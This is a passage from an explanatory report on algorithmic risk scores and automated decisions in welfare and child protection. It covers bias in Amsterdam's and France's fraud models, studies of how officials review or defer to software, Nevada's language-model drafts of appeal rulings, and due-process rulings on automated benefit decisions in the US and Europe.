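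France's family benefits fund, CNAF, scores the households it pays in order to find likely overpayments. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the code of earlier versions and showed that being unemployed, having a low income or living in a poor neighbourhood raised a person's score. In October 2024 a coalition of 15 organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the system.

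More errors can be expected in such households because benefits that depend on income have to change whenever income does, so someone with several short jobs has more chances to report a wrong figure. The score may therefore be accurate and still concentrate investigations on the people least able to cope with them. CNAF confirmed that it had never carried out a bias audit, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and Rotterdam said that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

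### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair score

Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check, with which it wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find problems in a larger share of the cases it did investigate, and avoid bias. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, which did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background. The designers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and they consulted experts and people it would affect. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home, but the score itself did not lead to a refusal.

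The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the results by group, which show why "fair" needs a definition.

| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What share did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of those flags were wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
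| What share of all applicants did it wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| What share of applicants with nothing to investigate did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the questions. But on the second question the model was unfair to Dutch applicants, because its flags were more likely to be wrong for them. The city chose to equalise the answers to the third question because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

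It could not have equalised everything. The first three rows are linked by multiplication:

Share of all applicants wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

The share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged is 53.0% × 33.3% = 17.7%. To match the Dutch figure of 13.7%, the city would have to flag fewer non-Dutch applicants or be wrong about only 26% or so of those it flagged. If it kept flagging at the same rate, flags would then be wrong more often for one group than for the other. This kind of conflict is unavoidable when the groups really differ in how often an application deserves investigation. The figures imply that 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applications deserved it. But investigators made these judgements, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The data can't show how much of the gap came from the applicants and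 how much from the people judging them.

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Problem cases counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if they had a Western one, and the reverse applied to cases without a problem. Before this change, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western applicants as Western ones. Afterwards, it wrongly flagged both groups at nearly the same rate. But the change also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which already disadvantaged parents.

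The city then used the corrected model on all new applications from June to August 2023. Its entry in the Algoritmeregister, the Dutch public register of government algorithms, listed equal treatment among the expected advantages. An article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the pilot's manager, de Koning, had "a good feeling" about it. But the bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance of finding a problem hardly changed. The city abandoned the model in November 2023.

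Lighthouse Reports explains the extra investigations well. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, but officials had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. This is the base-rate problem again. The designers had set the threshold too low for ordinary applicants and could have fixed the problem by raising it. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Lighthouse Reports also depended on the city to run its tests, and the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier figures, though the differences did not change the main results.

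### Whether scores spare people from checks

Supporters argue that an agency has to check someone, and that a score lets it check fewer people. In the invented example, the agency would have to investigate about 30,000 people at random to find 600 cheats, and 29,400 of those people would be honest. With the score, it finds as many cheats while investigating 4,400 honest people. Claimants as a whole gain a great deal from a score that works this well.

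Citizens gain only if the agency uses the score to investigate fewer people. A manager with enough investigators for 5,000 cases may keep all of them busy whether the score is good or bad. Amsterdam set out to reduce investigations and ended up with more. The Dutch tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically, which spared those parents a check, but the families it selected had their benefits suspended and often ended up with enormous debts. How much harm a wrong flag does depends on what the agency does next. An agency can reduce this harm without improving its data, as HMRC did when it replaced immediate suspension with a month's notice.

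Supporters also say that software is fairer than the officials it replaces. The odds ratios for the Dutch organised-fraud team suggest that officials can be worse. But when Amsterdam compared its first model with its officials, the model showed greater bias against vulnerable groups. The officials wrongly investigated women more often than men, but were slightly less likely to wrongly investigate applicants without Dutch nationality. The corrected model looked fairer than the officials in testing, but it replaced them completely during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two.

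An agency could investigate a small random sample of claimants every year to learn how common fraud is, whether the score detects it better than chance, and whether the score misjudges particular groups. The results wouldn't depend on officials' past suspicions. The agency would check some honest people, but it wouldn't single anyone out for their background. In May 2026 a Dutch commission went further and urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

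### Whether secrecy prevents cheating

Agencies often refuse to disclose what goes into a risk score, arguing that cheats would adapt. The Dutch government made this argument for SyRI, a system that combined records from several agencies to pick out people who might be breaking benefit, tax or labour law. The ministry responsible said that if it revealed which data and connections inspectors looked for, lawbreakers "would know exactly on which stored data they would have to concentrate". At the time, according to AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*, the ministry had results for only one project, in the town of Capelle aan den IJssel, where the system had produced 113 risk reports.

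In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not check how the system worked. The court also saw a danger of discrimination, because officials had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. The government did not appeal.

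Disclosing what a risk score uses could help people cheat if it uses facts they control. If software flags people who declare exactly the same earnings every month, a cheat who learns this will vary the figures. But claimants cannot change their age and are unlikely to change their nationality to avoid a benefits check, so publishing inputs like these would mainly help people who want to challenge their use. Disclosure can also improve behaviour, since a parent who learns that missing signatures make an investigation more likely will sign the contract.

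Amsterdam gave journalists the model's code and documentation while still developing it. The pilot was too short to show whether applicants would have exploited this information, so the size of that risk remains unknown. An agency worried about such exploitation could publish the model's inputs and bias test results but share the exact weights and threshold only with an independent auditor.

Dutch agencies kept more secret than the fear of cheating justifies. The tax authority gave its regulator false information about nationality, and its own officials could not see why a family had a high score. In Rotterdam, people under investigation could not find out whether the algorithm had picked them, even though it was too late for them to avoid attention and an explanation could have helped them correct a mistake.

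## Whether officials overrule the machine

Many laws rely on human review to protect citizens from faulty software. In human review, an official examines an automated output and has the authority to change it. This protects citizens only if officials notice mistakes and are willing to correct them. Dutch tax officials checked high-scoring families without knowing why they had scored high, and Michigan falsely accused thousands of people of fraud even when its staff took part in the findings.

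### What a review needs

Suppose software proposes to refuse a tenant's rent claim because a cousin's wages take the household over the income limit. In fact the cousin moved out in March. A caseworker has to approve the refusal before the letter goes out, and the tenant has a good chance of a correction only if the caseworker has:

- time to read the file and ring the tenant
- information that the software did not use, such as the tenant's own account of who lives in the flat
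- competence, which includes knowing the rules on shared households and what the software leaves out
- authority to grant the claim, not just to add a note to the file
- no penalty for disagreeing, such as a warning about slow work or an extra form for every change

Legal requirements are usually vaguer. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they describe reviewers who can override the software, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant evidence. A caseworker who approved the tenant's refusal without reading the file might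 still satisfy a law that restricts only fully automated decisions.

Even a diligent reviewer can make things worse, because officials also change outputs that were right:

Errors after review = wrong outputs the official misses + right outputs the official wrongly changes

Suppose software gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong. A caseworker who corrects 30 of those errors but wrongly changes 10 correct decisions leaves 30 errors. A second caseworker who corrects 10 errors but wrongly changes 45 correct decisions leaves 85, more than the software made alone. The second caseworker overrules the software more often (55 times against 40), so a high rate of disagreement does not prove that a review is working.

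### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is a tendency to defer to an automated system despite warning signs from other sources, or to stop looking for such signs. Psychologists have documented it in aviation and health care. Selective adherence is a tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. A caseworker with automation bias would approve an automated refusal whoever the tenant was, while one prone to selective adherence might approve it for a tenant with a Moroccan name but check it for a tenant with a Dutch one.

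*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested for both biases in three Dutch experiments. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers described the score as 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose which to believe.

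The researchers told a random selection of participants that an algorithm had produced the scores, and told the rest that human consultants had. If people have automation bias, more of them should dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher when they think the score came from an algorithm. In the second and third experiments, the researchers also varied this teacher's surname, which was either typically Dutch or "El Amrani", a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The participants in the first two experiments were citizens, since lay people can sit on Dutch school boards, and those in the third were civil servants.

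| Share who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher | Citizens, first experiment | Citizens, second experiment | Civil servants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 605 | 904 | 1,345 |
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from human consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher with a Dutch name | Not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher with a Moroccan name | Not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

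The rows on names leave out participants who were not of Dutch descent.

None of the experiments found automation bias. Most participants in every group ignored the score and dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment. Citizens treated scores from an algorithm and a consultant alike, while civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm's. But the task made it easy to disagree with the score, because the contradictory evidence appeared next to it and participants had no queue of other cases and no manager to answer to.

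The citizens did show selective adherence, though the evidence is thin. The gap between the two names was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction. It also came mostly from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the gap was one percentage point (11.6% against 10.6%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc could not establish that the gap differed between these two groups. They had expected algorithms to make the bias worse but found no sign of this.

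Civil servants showed the reverse pattern and were more lenient towards the teacher with the Moroccan name. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of them named the scandal when asked for an example of a government algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination and wary of algorithms. In support of this, civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms were not significantly less likely to follow one. Some participants may instead have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey from a panel with links to the government. If the scandal was the cause, the effect could fade as people forget it.

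### Advice that officials already agree with

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports a Dutch experiment on how police officers respond to AI advice that conflicts with their professional experience. The 124 officers each received up to three short scenarios: a burglary, a robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing. In each scenario, they had to choose one of two places to intercept the suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one of the two places. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the suspects to escape by motorway. The system recommended either the spot near the motorway or the other one, with or without a short explanation.

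Officers trusted the advice more when it matched their experience. Without an explanation, their average trust was 5.26 on a seven-point scale for matching advice and 4.73 for conflicting advice. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it. Explanations made no statistically significant difference, although a small difference might have shown up in a larger sample.

Psychologists call this pattern confirmation bias. It protects citizens when the software is wrong and the official's instinct is right, but not when both share the same prejudice, which can easily happen if the software was trained on officials' past decisions. It also limits what fairer software can achieve, because officials may reject the recommendations that would correct their bias.

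### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence from real decisions comes from child protection. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff decide whether to investigate the family. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that software calculates from public records about the family. The score estimates how likely the children are to enter foster care or become the subject of another report. If the foster-care score reaches 18, staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

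For some time after the launch, a fault fed wrong data into the calculation, often recording zeros where a family had a history. Most of the resulting scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. The fault allowed a rare test, because it would have been unethical to show staff wrong scores about real children as an experiment.

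Staff used the tool but did not follow it blindly. The share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45% after its launch, but the reports they chose matched the scores more closely. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one shown, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that staff had picked up on real problems.

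Staff were less good at catching scores that were too high. Overestimated scores made a clear difference only at the top of the scale. Staff investigated 66% of all reports that the system flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to close, and 57% of those it had flagged by mistake. Some of the wrongly flagged families may have needed a visit for other reasons, but the review was evidently worse at sparing parents needless investigations than at making sure that children got the investigations they needed.

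Staff may never have noticed that the scores were wrong. They could still reach a sound judgement because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's correct history in a separate system. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that these staff had time to inspect the records and had learned the job before the tool existed. New recruits may be less independent of the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than colleagues who had done the job without them.

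### Race and the workers' own judgement

A tool that relies on families' past contact with the authorities may give higher scores to Black families, whom American agencies investigate more often. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared four years of decisions by Allegheny workers with the decisions that the score alone would have produced. Following the score alone would have led to a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, which the workers' decisions reduced to nine. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this as workers correcting the tool's bias by overriding its mistakes.

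The larger gap is hypothetical because the county never let the tool decide alone. The comparison also does not show that workers with the tool were fairer than workers without it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities after the launch.

The workers told Cheng's team that they looked at a family's whole situation and made allowances for factors the tool could not take into account. In a related study the same year, Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed Allegheny workers and watched them at work. The workers knew that the score predicted events over the next two years, but they mainly wanted to know whether a child was safe now. They also felt pressure from the organisation over how they used the tool, so even these relatively independent reviewers were not entirely free to disagree with it.

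People's accounts of their own reasoning may be unreliable. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of real meetings instead. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers, some with access to a similar score, discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Those with the score paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they attributed the difference to the tool giving too much weight to old history or missing context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a team's decision.

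This could be sound judgement or confirmation bias, since a team can always find a reason to dismiss a number it doesn't like. Transcripts don't show what happened to the children, so they can't establish which it was.

### A randomised trial

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) did follow the children. In another Colorado county, between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children to two groups, and caseworkers could see a score only for the first. Teams of about five discussed each report and made the final decision. Using the score was voluntary, but the teams recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

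The researchers then combined six signs of harm from hospital records across the state, including injuries and exposure to drugs, into one index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose caseworkers could see the score, a small difference that was barely statistically significant. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower, though this result was not quite significant on its own. In some cases a technical problem kept the score from appearing when caseworkers tried to look at it. Those children did no better than the comparison group, which makes it more likely that the score itself caused the improvement.

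The caseworkers achieved this by choosing more of the children who were at risk of harm, not by obeying the score. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' notes and suggest that the score summarised a family's history quickly, which left caseworkers more attention for the new allegation and for what had changed at home.

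The tool did not use the new allegation. A child with no history could have a low score even if a caller described sexual abuse, which the law required the agency to investigate. Caseworkers had learned in training that the score left out the allegation, so they knew they had to assess it themselves. Grimon and Mills estimate that decisions based on the score alone would probably have been worse and less fair, but they could not test this directly because letting the software decide was neither legal nor practical.

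The results on race are promising but uncertain. Without the score, caseworkers investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than other low-scoring children, and with it the difference largely disappeared, but the sample included only about 170 Black children. The score may also have narrowed the gaps in harm between richer and poorer children and between ethnic groups, but these reductions were not statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported them as significant because of a software error, since corrected.

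A newer trial, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), found a similar benefit by a different route. It evaluated 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score along with the usual records. Children with the highest predicted risk became more likely to enter foster care or receive services, while little changed for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. These supervisors seem to have acted on high scores, so a tool can help without officials resisting it. In both trials, the tool added to the information officials already had.

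### Why Polish officials rarely disagreed

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories. An official interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software combined them with facts such as age and length of unemployment. The category determined which kinds of help the person could get, and people in the third category could get very little. Officials could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

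Jędrzej Niklas, a researcher who studied the system, attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. The first two mean that officials lacked conditions needed for a real review. They also had less independent information than hotline staff in Allegheny, because the software had already processed the answers from the interviews they conducted. To disagree, an official had to argue that the same facts deserved a different category.

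Whether officials overruled the software also depended on what it produced. An American caseworker who declines to investigate a family with a score of 16 has not necessarily rejected the score, because it is only one consideration. The Polish software produced the decision itself, so an official could accept it by doing nothing but needed a reason to disagree.

The low figure may still exaggerate how often officials accepted the system's decisions. An official who wanted an unemployed person to get more help could have recorded the interview answers more favourably, and the system would have counted the result as agreement. But this favourable treatment would have depended on the official's sympathy, and the unemployed person would have had no right to it. Poland abandoned the system after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government should have set out the use of personal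 data in a statute.

### Whether required oversight protects bad tools

Ben Green, the American scholar who surveyed the 41 policies, thinks that requirements for human oversight can do harm. The argument runs as follows:

1. People are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They accept bad advice, reject good advice and sometimes add biases of their own.
2. Training, explanations and the power to override do not reliably solve this problem.
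3. Policymakers nevertheless treat oversight as a safeguard, so they approve tools that they would otherwise consider too inaccurate or unfair.
4. Oversight therefore makes flawed tools look acceptable without making them safe, and it shifts blame to the reviewing official.

Green gives the example of a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on a score that predicts reoffending. The court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, arguing that the court has no reason to allow the score if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is, the judge's discretion does not remove the court's worries about its accuracy.

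The child-protection studies are the best evidence against the first step of the argument. Allegheny's staff compensated for many wrong scores, and Colorado's caseworkers apparently did better with a tool than without one. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result but weighs it against a larger body of evidence, much of it from criminal courts and from experiments with lay people. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The Colorado trial came later and tested experienced teams that had their own information. It shows that good oversight is possible, but not that a law requiring oversight will produce it, since Poland's officials also had the power to override.

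Another reply is that software will always have faults, and some would go uncorrected without a reviewer. De-Arteaga and colleagues make this point about the Allegheny fault. But Green does not propose removing officials. Green would require an agency to justify a tool in public before using it, show that the planned form of review works, and obtain democratic approval. If nobody would trust the tool without frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or drop it.

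This would have been a useful test for the Dutch tax authority's risk model. But the most convincing evidence comes from real use, and Colorado could not have shown in advance that the score would reduce injuries. A limited trial with a comparison group would solve this problem, provided the agency agreed beforehand to stop if the results were bad.

Some people value human review for reasons other than accuracy. A tenant may feel entitled to have a person consider their circumstances, even if software would make fewer mistakes on average. Green accepts that decisions involving ethical judgement and context need a human being. But an official who approves a refusal in seconds hasn't considered the tenant's circumstances, so officials need time and information for this kind of review too.

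### When software drafts the ruling

Language models can now write decisions as well as recommend them. In 2024 Nevada's unemployment agency arranged for Google to build a system for drafting rulings on benefit appeals. Under the plan, a human referee holds the hearing, and a language model then uses the transcript and documents to draft a ruling with reasons. The referee checks and edits the draft before the agency issues it. Officials hoped to cut the work on each ruling from hours to minutes.

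Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, objected that a referee can save that much time only by checking superficially. This may be too pessimistic, since a draft could spare the referee from typing up a decision already made, without any loss of care. But if the referee also relies on the model to decide which witness to believe, some of the time saved is time the referee would have spent weighing the evidence. A mistake about the facts could then be hard to undo, because courts usually accept a referee's findings of fact.

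A referee who held the hearing has independent information, like the Allegheny staff who heard the caller's account. A referee who received only the transcript and the draft would be more like the Polish officials. A draft also covers more of the decision than a child-protection score does. Colorado caseworkers still had the new allegation to assess alongside the score, but a complete draft ruling leaves the referee no separate part of the case to think through.

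The reasons in a draft ruling might help a referee find a mistake or make a wrong result more convincing. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in recommendations, even incorrect ones, while Selten and colleagues found no clear effect on police officers. None of these studies tested a full written ruling. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* reports that technology companies promised that AI would improve government services, but practitioners and researchers saw little evidence that it performed well enough to be consistent and secure. Models have improved quickly, so older error rates are a poor guide, but we can't infer from a model's improvement how well a referee checks its drafts.

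A more accurate model could even weaken the official's check on it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect officials to defer more as they gain experience with reliable systems. Suppose a referee handles 20 appeals a week, each with a draft decision from a model. If one draft in ten is wrong, the referee sees two bad drafts a week and stays alert. If one in 200 is wrong, a bad draft arrives about every ten weeks, and the referee may have stopped looking. Claimants as a group would still be much better off with the second model, even if the referee missed every error, because it produces about one bad draft in the time the first produces 20. But the claimant with the bad draft could no longer count on the referee to catch it.

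Agencies can design the work so that referees keep forming their own views. Green cites evidence that people use algorithmic advice better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing it. A referee could record the outcome and the main reasons straight after the hearing, before opening the draft. The agency could also add a few deliberately wrong drafts to each referee's work, withdraw them before any claimant received one, and count how many the referee caught. To find out whether referees make good drafts worse, it could have a second referee decide a sample of the same appeals without seeing a draft.

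## How citizens contest an automated decision

When the official responsible for checking decisions fails to catch a wrong refusal, the claimant has to get it corrected. The claimant can rely on due process, the legal requirement that the state follow a fair procedure when it takes something from a person. The tenant whose cousin moved out in March, for example, has to learn about the refusal and understand that the cousin's wages caused it. The tenant then has to get evidence that the cousin has left and put it before someone who can change the decision, while still having to pay the rent.

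| Step | How automation can break it | How automation can ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the decision | The message goes to an old phone number | A message arrives the same day, with the deadline for an appeal |
| Understanding it | The claimant sees only a code, such as "alternative income source" | The letter lists the figures and the rule that the software used |
| Getting the evidence | The records are with another agency, and the formula is secret | The claimant can download the records behind the decision |
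| Being heard | The appeal runs through the same software | The software passes disputed cases straight to an official |
| Being paid meanwhile | Payment stops as soon as the software finds a problem | Payment continues automatically until someone rules on the appeal |

Failure at any of the first four steps ends the challenge, so the chances multiply. If 80% of wrongly refused claimants get through each one, then:

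Share of wrong refusals corrected = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41%

A law that gave every claimant a perfect explanation would raise this figure only to 51%, because people would still drop out at the other three steps.

### Who appeals

Outside New York City, few American welfare claimants appeal, even when they know the agency is wrong. In Suffolk County, those who appealed were older on average than those who didn't (38 versus 32), less likely to have left school without a diploma (25% versus 36%), and more likely to have received assistance for three years or more. Lens's sample was small and not random, so these differences are suggestive at best, but they fit the idea that appealing takes some experience of the system. Claimants also don't divide neatly into those who appeal and those who don't, since the same person might let one penalty pass and contest the next.

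People who appealed cared about winning, but also about putting their whole case to someone impartial, which they cannot do when a program repeats a calculation.

*Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey from South Africa, where poor adults can claim one grant only online. The survey covered 900 people who had missed at least one month of the grant. Of those who had appealed a refusal, 26% had a tertiary education and 40% always had internet access, compared with 14% and 27% of those who had not appealed. Women were also more likely to appeal. The researchers did not control for other differences between the groups, so internet access itself may not explain who appealed.

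Some of the South Africans had not appealed because neighbours told them appealing changed nothing. In Suffolk County, friends and relatives had mostly encouraged people to appeal. An agency that counts appeals to measure its mistakes will therefore miss many mistakes, especially where appeals have a bad reputation.

### Payment until the hearing

Until 1970, New York City could stop a family's welfare after seven days' notice and a chance to object in writing. The family could get a hearing only afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the US Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first. Justice William Brennan reasoned that people who have lost their welfare may have nothing to live on while they wait, and that looking for food leaves them little time to fight an agency.

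The ruling protects most of the steps. The agency must give reasons in advance. Claimants may speak in person, because many could not make their case well in a letter. They may also question witnesses and bring a lawyer if they can find one. The person who decides must be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and explain the result. These protections are harder to apply to software. A tenant can ask a caseworker why she thinks the cousin still lives in the flat, but if a program made that finding, the official at the hearing may know only its output.

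In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court limited the right to be paid while awaiting a hearing, allowing the government to stop disability benefits first. Judges now weigh what the claimant stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that this test can undervalue scrutiny of software. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to examine a program that wrongly took $2,000 from one claimant. The examination looks wasteful if the judge considers only that claimant, but if the same fault affected 1,000 people, the examination would recover $2 million. Citron's example was Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of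 income and asset limits that were not in the law.

Receiving payments during an appeal can also be risky for the claimant. American Medicaid recipients who ask for a hearing in time can usually keep their services, but the state may reclaim the cost if they lose. Scotland removes much of this risk for some disability benefits. Citizens Advice's *Appealing to the First-tier Tribunal (Social Security Chamber)* explains that claimants can apply for Short-term Assistance while challenging a decision. They do not have to repay it if they lose. An agency could easily program a rule like this, since the software only has to continue an existing payment when an appeal arrives.

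### The formulas that cut home care

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas judged how many hours of home care each disabled person on Medicaid needed. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, received 56 hours a week. Then a nurse entered Dobbs's answers into a new program, which allowed her 32, although her condition had not improved. The journalist Colin Lecher described the case in *The Verge* in 2018.

The nurse worked through more than 280 questions. The program used about 60 of the answers to place each person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Someone who needed more help than was typical for their group lost hours, and the nurse could not add them back.

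Small differences in the answers could also change a person's hours substantially. Suppose people who need full help with four daily tasks get 40 hours a week, and people who need it with three get 32. If a nurse records "some help" with eating instead of "full help", the person loses eight hours. Some answers made no sense. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. The company that installed the program had also made mistakes in how the program handled cerebral palsy and diabetes, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours.

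When people in Arkansas asked why they had lost care, nurses told them that the computer had decided. Even an honest letter listing their new hours of care would not have revealed the program's faults. Legal Aid of Arkansas found them by suing the state and questioning the people responsible for the program. In 2018 a state judge stopped Arkansas from using the formula because officials had not properly informed the public about it or invited comments before adopting it. If officials had published the formula first, doctors and disabled people could have objected before anyone lost care, whereas an appeal comes only after a decision.

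Idaho's case was more directly about due process. From 2011 the state used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Some people's budgets shrank sharply, and the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho brought a class action for about 4,000 people. It emerged that officials had built the formula from past records after discarding roughly two-thirds of them as incomplete or implausible. In 2016 a federal judge ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the formula was too unreliable and that the state's procedures violated due process. People needed to know why their budget had changed, and many could not have appealed without help.

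Both lawsuits needed lawyers, experts and years of work. Citron's proposals would have made an ordinary hearing more useful. Software would keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, agencies would publish and test the code, and hearing officers would have to explain why they relied on the computer. With an audit trail, Dobbs could at least have seen which answers put her in the 32-hour group.

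### Who may look inside the software

Dutch livestock farmers needed permits if their nitrogen emissions could damage nature reserves, and a government program called AERIUS calculated the effect. Environmental groups contested several permits. In May 2017 the Council of State ruled that automated decisions can put the parties in unequal positions, because the government knows which choices, data and assumptions went into the program and its opponents do not. The court therefore required officials to disclose these fully, in good time and without waiting for a request.

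This rule protects claimants' access to evidence without requiring them to guess what to ask for. Three years later, the court that struck down SyRI also objected that it could not check the risk model. But disclosure does little against a harsh rule that is already public. The court that issued this ruling was at the time still accepting the all-or-nothing repayments of the childcare benefits scandal.

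In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The transparency organisation Civio had found that BOSCO rejected some people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court held that neither reason justified keeping the code secret.

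Few people on low incomes could find a fault in BOSCO by reading its code, and the ruling took seven years. Civio can read the code for them, and a fault it finds may affect thousands of households. But a household that wants its own discount this winter needs something simpler, such as a letter stating which income figure the program used.

### European rights to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them. Public agencies can use the last exception, so the article does not ban automated benefit decisions.

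A ruling against the German credit agency SCHUFA makes it harder for public agencies to avoid these limits by having an official sign whatever the software recommends. SCHUFA had given a woman a credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning would probably have covered Poland's job centres, where officials rarely changed the category the software assigned.

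In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer could demand an understandable account of how the assessment had used their data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending a complicated formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

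For the tenant, such an explanation could be: "We counted your cousin's wages. Without them, you would have qualified." The tenant would then know what to prove. But a clear explanation does not by itself correct a wrong decision, so the tenant also needs an official who will accept the proof.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if an official made the final choice. The right covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. The EU has postponed its rules on these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so claimants probably cannot rely on the right before then. The right may not cover programs like BOSCO, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules people have written.

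### South Africa's automated grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults under 60 with little or no income. It pays R370 a month, about US$23, to roughly eight million people. No caseworker assesses a claim. Instead, the software of the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) vets every claimant again each month:

1. It searches government databases, such as those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance, for signs of other support.
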